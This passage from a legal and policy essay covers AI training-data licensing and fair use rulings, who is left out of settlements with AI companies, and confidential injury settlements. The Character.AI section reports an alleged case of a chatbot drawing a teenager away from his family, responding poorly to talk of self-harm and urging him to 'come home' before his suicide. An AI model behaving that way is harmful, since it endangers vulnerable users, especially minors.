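Courts can avoid this circularity by first asking whether the use has a new, transformative purpose. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had printed small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. It had paid for other images in the book but failed to agree on a price for these. The Second Circuit held that the use was fair. Copyright owners can't gain control over a transformative use by offering to license it, and a publisher's willingness to pay for some images doesn't mean it has to pay.

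That protection has gaps. In 2018 the same court ruled against TVEyes, a service that recorded television broadcasts and let subscribers search them and watch clips. The judges ruled this way largely because TVEyes had deprived Fox News of revenue from licensing that kind of access, even though they thought the service was at least somewhat transformative.

The other limit on rights accretion is that some users take risks. Asay (2019), in *Risk Taking and Rights Balancing in Intellectual Property Law*, describes Gibson's worry as one about "risk-averse actors", which doesn't describe the largest AI companies well. Anthropic and Meta downloaded books from pirate libraries, and AI companies face so many copyright suits because they copied before getting permission. When a well-funded company refuses to pay and wins, the public's right to copy grows. The theory fits smaller buyers better, such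 as a start-up that can't afford a lawsuit or a university whose lawyers avoid risk. But a large company's licence also counts as evidence of a market, whether the company bought it out of caution, convenience or both.

### How courts have applied the argument to AI

Thomson Reuters has twice won on the licensing-market argument, even though it had never licensed its headnotes for AI training. It had refused Ross's request for a licence to use Westlaw content because Ross was a competitor.

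Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard the case in Delaware, left the market question to a jury in 2023 but changed his mind in February 2025. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), he held that Ross had not produced enough evidence that there was no potential market for licensing training data. Because fair use is a defence, Ross had the burden of proof, and Thomson Reuters did not need a single contract to show that a market existed.

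The Third Circuit agreed in September 2026, writing that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing" (quoted in Mills). The judges also noted that Thomson Reuters used headnotes to train its own AI products, and held that the lack of licences to other companies did not prove that there was no market.

Mills's headline, that emerging licensing markets defeat fair use, overstates the ruling. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and began with direct competition. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. A court could have found market harm from those facts alone. Five months earlier, the same appeals court had ruled that a website called UpCodes was probably making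 fair use when it republished building standards. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes that result partly to the owner's failure to prove that the website had taken its market. Neither ruling depended on AI companies' licences with other owners.

Two federal judges in San Francisco rejected the licensing-market argument in June 2025, within two days of each other. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup accepted that a market for licensing books to train AI might develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle the authors to it because training was fair use.

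Judge Vince Chhabria reached the same conclusion in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by novelists and other writers over Meta's Llama models. The evidence of a licensing market was stronger than in the Ross case, since Meta had looked into licensing books and discussed spending up to $100 million. Chhabria still refused to count the lost licensing fees. He reasoned that counting fees for a transformative use would make the analysis circular, and the copyright owner would always win. He thought that if training without permission were illegal, AI companies would find a way to pay.

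Chhabria thought authors could often win by showing market dilution, meaning that a flood of AI-written books takes sales from human-written ones, but the authors in his case had offered almost no evidence of it. A copyright owner who can prove dilution doesn't need the licensing-market argument. Rijo reported that several outside briefs supporting OpenAI attack the dilution theory, possibly for this reason.

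A third California judge, Eumi Lee, had declined to take a side in March 2025, when music publishers asked her to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while their case continued, arguing in part that the training was harming the licensing market. She refused, pointing out that they wanted her to define that market before anyone had decided whether training was fair use.

| Decision | Was the use transformative? | Did lost licence fees count against the copier? |
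|---|---|---|
| *Texaco*, Second Circuit, 1994 | No | Yes, because a clearinghouse sold photocopying licences |
| *Ross*, trial court, February 2025 | No | Yes, as harm to a potential market |
| *Bartz*, trial court, June 2025 | Yes | No |
| *Kadrey*, trial court, June 2025 | Yes | No |
| *Ross*, Third Circuit, September 2026 | No | Yes, as harm to a developing market |

In all five decisions, whether the judge counted the lost licence fees (last column) depended on whether the judge thought the copier had a new purpose (middle column). Judges who saw a new purpose disregarded the fees. The number of licences made little difference. Thomson Reuters won without having sold any, and the authors suing Meta lost despite evidence that Meta had considered buying licences.

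In May 2025, the US Copyright Office took a position between the two sides. Its report on generative AI training concluded that unlicensed use should count against an AI company under the fourth fair use factor where licences are available to meet the company's needs. Where the barriers to licensing can't be overcome, there is no working market to harm, and the factor may favour fair use. On this approach, the answer could differ between record labels, which can license millions of songs in one contract, and the owners of ordinary web pages, whom nobody could contact one by one. Each new licensing scheme would also improve the owners' legal position. A group of web publishers and technologists has launched one such scheme, Real Simple Licensing, which lets a website state its terms in a standard format and collects royalties for many owners together, much as the Copyright Clearance Center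 did for photocopying.

The report doesn't bind judges, and Alsup and Chhabria both rejected its view of lost licence fees the following month. The federal government has also taken inconsistent positions, since OpenAI quoted a US government brief in support of fair use in November 2026.

Lawyers disagree about how much the Third Circuit has changed. Madigan (2026) states the copyright owners' view in its title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Both may be right, but a generative AI company can still argue that its product doesn't substitute for the books or articles it trained on. If a judge accepts that and finds training transformative, the decision's passage about licensing will matter much less.

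### Whether the deals prove anything

The dispute is now before Judge Stein in the OpenAI case. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that robust licensing markets for AI training exist and that harm to them counts. Sag (2026) replies in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licences "granting access or avoiding litigation do not establish a broader market", and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet.

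Good evidence supports Sag's point about access. Public Knowledge reports that more than 88 percent of top-ranked US news outlets were blocking AI companies' web crawlers. An AI company that wants today's articles may have to pay for them even if it has the right to train on whatever it can reach. AI companies also pay for retrieval and display in many of the news deals, and a deal that excludes training, like Le Monde's with Perplexity, is not evidence of a market for training licenses.

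In music, Udio and Suno signed their first licences with the major labels to end lawsuits. A payment made to settle a lawsuit reflects the cost and risk of a trial as well as the value of the songs.

But some deals look like payment for permission. A company that only wanted to read a HarperCollins book could have bought a copy for perhaps $20, and under Alsup's later ruling it could have scanned that copy and trained on it. The buyer instead agreed to pay $5,000 for three years. It did so in 2024, before any judge had ruled on generative AI training, and part of the price may have been insurance against losing in court. Public Knowledge, which thinks training is fair use, concedes that the number and size of the deals undermine the claim that licensing is too cumbersome to work.

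The buyer's motive is a poor test of whether a licence should count as evidence of a market, because every licence signed while the law is unclear gives the buyer some protection from a dispute. Ignoring all such licences would prevent owners from proving a market until the law already required payment, when they would no longer need the proof, but counting all of them would let cautious buyers decide the law for everyone else. A judge could instead look at what the buyer received, and count a licence if the buyer already had lawful access, faced no lawsuit and paid only for the right to train. Few of the published deals clearly pass this test, and a court would usually need to see the full contract to know. Gibson also favoured a small change in how courts use information about licences, because bigger remedies tended to create more problems than they solved.

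Stein has to follow the Second Circuit's decisions, including *Texaco*, *Bill Graham* and *TVEyes*. If he finds that OpenAI's training was transformative, *Bill Graham* gives him grounds to disregard the licences, including those OpenAI signed with News Corp and the Associated Press. The Copyright Alliance argues that training isn't transformative. It relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which made it harder to defend a commercial use that shares the original's purpose. If Stein accepts that argument, *Texaco* would let him count the lost licence fees, and plaintiffs in New York would be able to use other companies' contracts against AI companies that have never signed a licence.

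## Who negotiates, and who is left out

A small group of companies and lawyers negotiated the contracts that Judge Stein may now treat as evidence of a market. Each side had something the other needed, usually a large legal claim or the money to settle one, and most people whose work or data goes into AI systems have neither.

### Where bargaining power comes from

A copyright owner's bargaining power depends first on registration, because an author who didn't register in time usually can't claim statutory damages and has to prove a financial loss from the copying. That loss may be little more than the price of the book.

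A claim is worth more when it covers a large catalogue. Universal and Sony's second suit against Suno is worth about $45 million even at the minimum award per recording. A songwriter with ten registered songs could expect $7,500 at that rate and would need much the same lawyers. The Loyola Entertainment Law Review adds that compositions have few advocates comparable to the big record companies, which speak up for recordings. The music publishers suing Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs are an exception.

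An AI company's bargaining power comes from being able to pay, or to keep fighting until the other side gives up, but having very little money can also help. Clearview AI, which runs a search engine for faces, could not afford a large cash settlement with the people suing it over their photographs, so the plaintiffs negotiated for a share of the company.

The lawyers in a class action get their power from the judge who certifies the class. In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup's order turned three writers' lawsuit into a claim over nearly half a million books. Named plaintiffs are supposed to keep the lawyers in check, and the Authors Guild credits those in this case with helping to shape the notices and the plan for dividing the money.

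Judge Hamilton recounted in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) that all eight original class representatives refused the settlement, and that the lead lawyers replaced them with four people who accepted it. The lead lawyers blamed strategic disagreements with the representatives' own attorneys, some of whom wanted only limits on Clearview's conduct, while others were willing to bankrupt the company.

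Mediators can't impose terms, but each side tells them things it won't tell the other. Wayne Andersen, who mediated the Clearview talks, is a retired federal judge, as is the mediator who brokered the Anthropic deal. Andersen saw Clearview's revenue statements, but the trial judge who approved the settlement did not, so she relied partly on his account of what the company could pay. The appeals court told her to examine the finances herself if the parties return with a similar deal.

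### Authors outside the Anthropic settlement

Most of the files Anthropic downloaded are not on the works list. Some were duplicates, and others fell outside the class definition, for example because the owner had not registered the copyright in time. Foreign authors are especially likely to have missed out, because most countries have no copyright register and US registration is an extra step.

Owners of unlisted books can still sue, but few lawyers would take a case about one pirated copy of one book when statutory damages are unavailable. They would do better suing as a group, but a court might then have to calculate the loss on each book separately.

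Including owners of unregistered work in the settlement could have caused a different problem. In 2011 the Second Circuit rejected a class settlement between publishers and freelance writers whose articles had gone into electronic databases without permission. That settlement covered unregistered articles, but at the lowest rate. Some of the writers who negotiated it owned unregistered articles, but all of them also owned registered ones, so they had no strong reason to care how the money was split. The judges accepted that the unregistered claims were worth less, but they couldn't tell how much less because nobody had bargained solely for the people who held them.

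The Anthropic settlement avoids that conflict by excluding unregistered books, which also leaves their owners with little say. Authors Alliance thought the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement, but the judge declined to consider objections from anyone who was not a class member, including authors who objected to being excluded.

### Textbook authors and their publishers

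Textbook authors are in the class, but many are now in dispute with their own publishers, because the settlement's default 50-50 split doesn't cover educational works.

On 27 October 2026 the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, which is not a party to the Bartz case, told the court that some publishers were claiming 85 to 95 percent of the payment for a book, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026). On a final payment of about $3,127 a book, that would leave the author with roughly $160 to $470, compared with about $1,560 under an even split. The publishers may be copying the division of sales income, since textbook royalties are often 10 to 15 percent. Whether a payment for piracy should follow the same split is debatable and depends partly on the contract.

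Many authors no longer have that contract, or can't afford a lawyer to argue about it. The association also said that many missed an email giving them 30 days to respond, although class counsel had told it the actual limit was at least 60. The association asked the court to make sure nobody loses a claim on a technicality. About three dozen claimants had sought its help, which shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The court had not ruled when the letter became public.

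Other authors have also struggled with the claims website. *Anthropic Settlement* (Powers, 2026) describes authors wrongly warning each other that they had to submit a form to get paid. The status of one of Powers's own books had changed from agreed to disputed because of confusion over a name.

None of the three named plaintiffs in the Anthropic case was there as a textbook author. Their absence matters less than it did for the freelance writers, because the settlement doesn't assign textbook authors a lower share. But each textbook author has to bargain with a publisher that probably has the contract on file and lawyers on staff.

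### Musicians

Labels own the recordings that session musicians play on, so they could license them to Suno and Udio without involving the musicians. The musicians' union sued Universal and Warner on 5 June 2026 for breach of a labour contract that requires labels putting a recording to a new use to pay the musicians and notify the union.

The American Federation of Musicians' *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* alleges that the labels licensed thousands of covered recordings, paid the musicians nothing and refused to identify the recordings. The union had not seen the deals, so it relied on press releases and news reports.

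Universal replied that the clause applies only when another union agreement already sets a rate for the new use, and none does for AI. Warner accused the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. The suit may well be partly a bargaining tactic, since the union is negotiating its next contract with the major labels. Talks were due to resume on 3 November, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *Human Made Human Paid* (2026). Judge Edgardo Ramos was considering the labels' motions to dismiss in mid-September. If he lets the case proceed, the labels might have to hand over the licences, as Houghton (2026) pointed out in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*.

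Other musicians have brought claims that a label can't settle for them. On 31 August the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three others filed a proposed class action against Suno in Boston. They accuse Suno of exploiting their identities by generating songs in response to their names, and of storing "voiceprints", the characteristics that make a voice recognisable. The complaint contains no copyright claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*.

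They amended the suit on 24 November, adding 16 plaintiffs, including The Chicks and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. Houghton (2026) explained in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* that the additions answer one of Suno's objections, that the original four could not sue under the laws of states where they didn't live. The claims now rely on laws in 14 states and Puerto Rico that let people control commercial use of their identity, and on an Illinois biometric data law.

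The amended complaint also covers Suno's licensed model, v6. The plaintiffs argue that a label's licence for a recording doesn't include the performer's identity, and that a prompt with Colón's name still produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. Suno says its models turn artists' names into general descriptions of musical style. Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss a day after the amendment because there was a new complaint, not because she found the claims strong.

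Not all these plaintiffs are independent, since The Chicks made their best-known albums for major labels. Independent musicians who own their copyrights have brought other suits. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Fresh IP Claims From Independent Artists* reported that the country singer Tony Justice sued Suno and Udio, arguing that independent artists control most publicly available music. That could be true by number of songs, though not by number of plays. David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter and songwriter, leads a group that sued Google in March 2026, the fourth AI company it has targeted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026). These are also proposed class actions. Until a judge certifies a class, the musicians speak only for themselves and have far less bargaining power than Universal.

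### Do licence costs protect the largest developers?

Afiesh argues that settlements sideline smaller AI companies and reduce competition. Amazon can easily pay a fee that a start-up may be unable to afford, and each licence the large companies buy helps copyright owners argue that everyone else should pay. Large developers also have a head start over new companies, because they trained their early models before there was much of a market for training data, and Anthropic's settlement let it keep its models.

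Rough comparisons suggest how large an obstacle licensing fees could be. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that builds open models. Licensing one publisher's work at the $20 million to $25 million a year that Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times would use up most of that funding. At the HarperCollins offer's total price of $5,000 per book for three years' use, 100,000 books would cost $500 million. By comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its 2024 V3 model at $5.6 million.

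These prices are for famous publishers and individually licensed books, and a small buyer would presumably negotiate lower ones. Licences are also not the main barrier to building the most advanced models. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, mostly for hardware and staff. A company that can't afford that won't be at the frontier even with free data. The competition argument is stronger for universities, nonprofits and start-ups building smaller models.

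They do have alternatives:

- **Public-domain and openly licensed text.** In 2025 a group led by the nonprofit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text. Two models trained on it, each with seven billion parameters, performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size. Those were already two years old, and the collection is short of recent news and fiction.
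- **Synthetic data**, meaning text that another model has written. It is cheap, but the model that wrote it probably learned from unlicensed books. Some AI companies' terms also forbid using their models' output to build a competitor.
- **Pooled licences.** A collecting society can sell one licence for many owners' work, and a fee that depends on revenue costs a start-up little at first. Real Simple Licensing is an attempt at this, but a pool is useful only if enough owners join.

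A small developer could also buy used books and scan them. At $10 each, 100,000 books would cost $1 million, plus the cost of scanning. Judge Alsup found buying and scanning books in this way lawful, but a start-up might hesitate to risk its survival on one trial judge's opinion.

Developers that release their models for anyone to download have an extra problem, because most licence terms are written for companies that control their product. These developers can't count how often people use a downloaded model, or withdraw every copy when a licence ends. Some also publish their training data, which makes them easier to sue. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, has said that copyright suits haven't much changed how companies get data but have made them far more secretive about it.

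No study has yet shown that licence fees drove a developer out of the market. Afiesh's claim is plausible for small and open developers that need current or in-copyright material, but it does little to explain why a few companies dominate.

### Readers, researchers and libraries

Readers and libraries usually have no claim to sell, so deals can be made without their agreement, even when they stand to gain or lose a lot. The Google Books settlement would have given every public library in the United States free access to the full collection on at least one terminal. Library associations didn't negotiate the settlement, though they asked the court to supervise Google's prices. Judge Chin rejected it for good reasons concerning authors, but his decision also meant that readers didn't get the free access.

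Licensing also gives websites a reason to restrict access to material that used to be open. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. In August 2025 it said it would block the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, from most of its pages because AI companies had been using the archive to get around Reddit's rules. Historians who rely on the archive had no part in the dispute.

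*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) measured the wider trend in a large public collection of web text that many developers train on. Between 2023 and 2024, sites holding about 5 percent of the text, and more than 28 percent of the text from the most important and best-maintained sources, told AI crawlers to stay away entirely. The paper warns that these restrictions also affect academic and noncommercial users. Some of those sites would have done so even without a licensing market, to save on server costs or to keep readers, so private deals account for only part of the change.

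### The two Clearview settlements

Clearview copied billions of photographs from public websites and used AI to map the faces in them so they could be searched. Two groups of claimants settled with the company, with very different results.

The first suit, in May 2020, came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Illinois branch and four other advocacy groups, including organisations for survivors of sexual assault and for Latina immigrants. Most people would have had trouble suing Clearview, but Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's faceprint, and it allows private lawsuits.

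The groups sought and won limits on what Clearview could do. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) bars the company from giving private businesses or individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, apart from exceptions in the Illinois law. Clearview also had to stop serving Illinois police and other state and local agencies for five years, until May 2027. According to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*, the company also agreed to let Illinois residents block their faces from search results and to stop giving individual police officers free trial accounts without their employers' knowledge.

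A handful of organisations used an Illinois law to win a rule that protects people in every state. But their agreement still lets Clearview sell to federal agencies and to police outside Illinois, and it gives only Illinois residents a way to opt out. Only the parties can ask the court to enforce the agreement.

The class action combined cases on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face data was in the database. After the first talks failed over money, the two sides agreed to give the class the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in Clearview, payable if the company went public or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since final approval. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls this a "future stakes settlement" and describes it as a new way to recover something from a company that can't pay a judgment.

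| | ACLU settlement | Class settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Six advocacy groups | Representatives of everyone in the database |
| New limits on Clearview | Permanent limits on private access; a five-year ban on Illinois agencies | None |
| Money for people in the database | None | A stake worth about $51.75 million in January 2024, before fees |
| Result | A state judge entered it as an order in May 2022 | A trial judge approved it in March 2025; an appeals court threw out the approval in July 2026 |

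After payments to lawyers and named plaintiffs, the class would have received around $31 million at that valuation, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview fights to give away 23% of facial recognition business*. If ten million people had filed claims, the average payment would have been about $3.

In December 2024, 22 states and the District of Columbia got permission to oppose Clearview AI's privacy settlement (Bloomberg Law, *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement*, 2024). On appeal, the states argued that the settlement should stop Clearview from using class members' faces or at least let everyone opt out (Bloomberg Law, *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States*, 2025). Two objectors added that the deal gave victims a financial interest in the growth of the business that had harmed them.

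The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, found neither argument a reason to reject the deal. It noted that the ACLU settlement had already weakened the class's best claims for an injunction by barring Clearview from giving private parties face data except as the Illinois law allows, and by requiring an opt-out for Illinois residents. The advocacy groups' settlement had therefore left the class with less to bargain for.

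The deal failed because of how it divided the money. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the fund, residents of California, New York and Virginia five each, and everyone else one. All the representatives who approved this lived in one of those four states. Hamilton thought the ratios might be fair, because the Illinois claims were the strongest, but nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share. He relied on the freelance writers' case, which involved the same flaw.

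### How much the safeguards help

Defenders of class settlements say that outsiders get notice, can opt out and can object at a hearing. In the Anthropic case, notice reached owners of nearly every listed work, and the judge answered the objections on their merits even though class counsel called many of them procedurally improper. The hearing was a weaker safeguard because, according to Authors Alliance, each objector got only a couple of minutes.

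The Clearview appeal is the best evidence that objecting can work, because two class members overturned a nationwide settlement. But Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool were not typical members, since both work for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that has been challenging class settlements for decades. Safeguards such as notice and hearings also apply only to class settlements, so nobody had to notify session musicians before Warner signed with Suno, or hold a hearing for Reddit's users.

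Another reply is that legislatures exclude people too. The legal scholar Jessica Litman's "Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History" (1987) showed that Congress left much of the drafting of the 1976 Copyright Act to negotiations between affected industries. Groups absent from those negotiations tended to do badly. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared opinion surveys with policy outcomes on nearly 1,800 US questions. They found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once the views of the wealthy and organised interests were taken into account. Critics have pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agree on most issues, so the study is weaker evidence about who usually gets their way than it might seem.

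Voters can't remove Universal's lawyers the way they can remove a legislator. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, sometimes bargain for people who have no claim of their own or can't easily pursue one, as they did for teenagers in the Meta settlement. Legislation can also give outsiders the power to bargain. The ACLU of Illinois led the campaign for the 2008 biometric law, and the advocacy groups used that law to sue Clearview in 2020. When California and Virginia passed their own privacy laws, Clearview extended its opt-out to residents of those states, which the class settlement would not have required.

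## Confidential settlements of injury and death claims

Settlements of injury and death claims usually don't get the public review that the Clearview class settlement got. The first prominent lawsuits over chatbot harm to young people ended in confidential settlements.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where they play fictional characters and imitate real people. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies. She alleged that it had drawn her son away from his family and responded poorly when he wrote about harming himself. One chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died, according to court filings described in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental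 health harms*.

Garcia also sued Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had never run the app. The founders had worked on Google's conversational model LaMDA. The families' lawyers say the two men left in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot they had built. In August 2024 Google rehired them and licensed some of Character.AI's technology. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) values the deal at $2.7 billion. Garcia called Google a co-creator of the app, but a Google spokesperson had said the company played no part in developing it, according to Particle News.

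The licence is fairly weak evidence against Google. Google signed it about six months after Setzer died, so the licence can't have contributed to his death, and a company that buys the right to use a technology isn't normally liable for the seller's own product. Garcia's stronger argument was that Google had earlier supplied the underlying technology and computing infrastructure. But the licence did show how close the companies were, and Google could pay a large judgment, which Character.AI probably could not.

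On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. According to Law360's timeline of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, she decided that the app could count as a product for product liability claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its chats. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbots wrote, but Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that their output was speech at that stage. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component supplier. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway's rulings did not establish what had happened.

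On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. Character.AI, its founders and Google also settled four other families' cases, from Texas, Colorado and New York. The filings contained no settlement terms or admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the parties had 90 days to finalise the Florida agreement or reopen the case.

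In February an Orlando law firm demanded a share of the fees from the Character.AI settlement and complained that it had been "left in the dark about the deal", as Law360 put it. The final dismissal came only in October, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy the same month. Outsiders can't tell how the defendants divided the cost, or whether Character.AI had paid its share by then. If it hadn't, the families may have had to claim that share alongside its other creditors.

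### What no court decided

Other plaintiffs can still cite Conway's order. But no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, which leaves at least five questions without a final answer:

- *Whether a chatbot is a product.* If it is, its maker can be strictly liable for a defect, meaning that the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern whom JURIST quotes, opposes strict liability for AI. He argues that courts see the injuries but not the less visible benefits, and would discourage systems that do more good than harm.
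- *Whether its output is protected speech.* A yes would make it hard to hold a company liable for what its chatbot wrote. It might still be liable for other things, such as failing to check users' ages.
- *What duty a company owes to minors.* Garcia alleged that Character.AI had failed to take ordinary care with them. A jury would have had to decide what ordinary care required in 2023 and 2024, for example whether the app should have alerted a parent or ended the conversation.
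- *How to prove causation.* Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else liable for a suicide, and Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. Both sides would have needed experts on what would probably have happened without the app.
- *When a licensee, investor or founder is liable.* One founder argued that he had never done business in Florida and that its courts had no power over him. Garcia replied that he controlled the company so completely that it was his alter ego. The defendants settled about a month later.

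The duty and causation questions depend heavily on the facts, so a verdict for Garcia would not have bound anyone else on those questions. An appeal on the product or speech question would have been more useful to people outside the case.

### How lasting the safety changes were

Character.AI made its biggest safety change before it settled. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 could no longer have open-ended chats with its characters, and it introduced age checks. In a statement quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called its limits "more conservative than our peers". After the settlements, the company and the families' law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, said in a joint statement that Character.AI would push the rest of the industry to adopt similar standards.

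The lawsuits and pressure from regulators probably both contributed to the change. The settlements may also have made the limits a contractual duty, but only the parties would know, and probably only they could enforce it. A statute would bind any owner of the app. California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. As passed, it doesn't ban minors from open-ended chats, so a new owner could restore them without breaking the law.

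This became a practical concern on 12 October 2026, when Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and its filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal costs (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

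Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect users in any sale. They warned that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They also set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. According to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), the company's template sale contract contained none of them.

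The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company that had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. The contract it signed on 16 November covered privacy, age checks and minors, but only through assurances from Character.AI that expired when the sale closed. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) found no commitment by the buyer to any safety or privacy rules after the sale. The contract also required a court order freeing the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Anyone hurt by those conversations who had not yet sued would then have to pursue what was left of the bankrupt company or try to prove a case against Google.

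Character.AI at first kept even the name of the buyer's backer secret, telling the court that disclosing it would expose the backer's investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge let the bid open the auction only if the company named the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

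At the states' urging, the court also ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman. A Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist. The Oregon Department of Justice called her a "court-appointed monitor" in Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), but that term overstates her role. Her job is to advise the judge on how a sale would affect users' privacy, not to supervise how a new owner treats minors.

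By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who formally opposed the sale. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, about a tenth of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The states also argued that nobody could lawfully take over the platform without the safeguards that state law requires.

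At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, up from $10 million in November. That bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, plus certain legal claims, for $20 million. Character.ai said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no accounts of under-18 users, or their data, would go to the buyer. Judge Brendan Shannon still has to approve both sales, and has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

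Excluding minors' accounts is a real gain, and the states' objection is the most likely reason for it. But the data may still include children who gave a false age, and the exclusion doesn't stop the buyer from opening the chats to new users under 18. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but this is a voluntary promise of the kind the states complained about in October.

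Character.AI says it trains on users' conversations, and Jones points out that nobody has established whether Setzer's chats are still in its data or helped train the models it now sells. Garcia's settlement may have required the company to delete them, but outsiders have no way to check.

Private settlements also did not resolve the states' own claims. Kentucky has sued Character.AI over sexual content, self-harm and its use of children's data, and is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring the company to change its conduct, according to State AG Report.

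### Tesla's settlements and the Benavides trial

Death cases involving driver-assistance software offer a comparison because some have reached a jury. Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in California in 2018 when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a highway barrier. Tesla settled with his family in April 2024, just before the trial, and asked the court to keep the amount secret.

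*Benavides v. Tesla* went to a verdict. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer, and the amount became public only after the trial.

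On 1 August 2025 the federal jury in Miami put the losses at about $129 million and assigned Tesla 33 percent of the blame, making its share $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million, four times the rejected offer.

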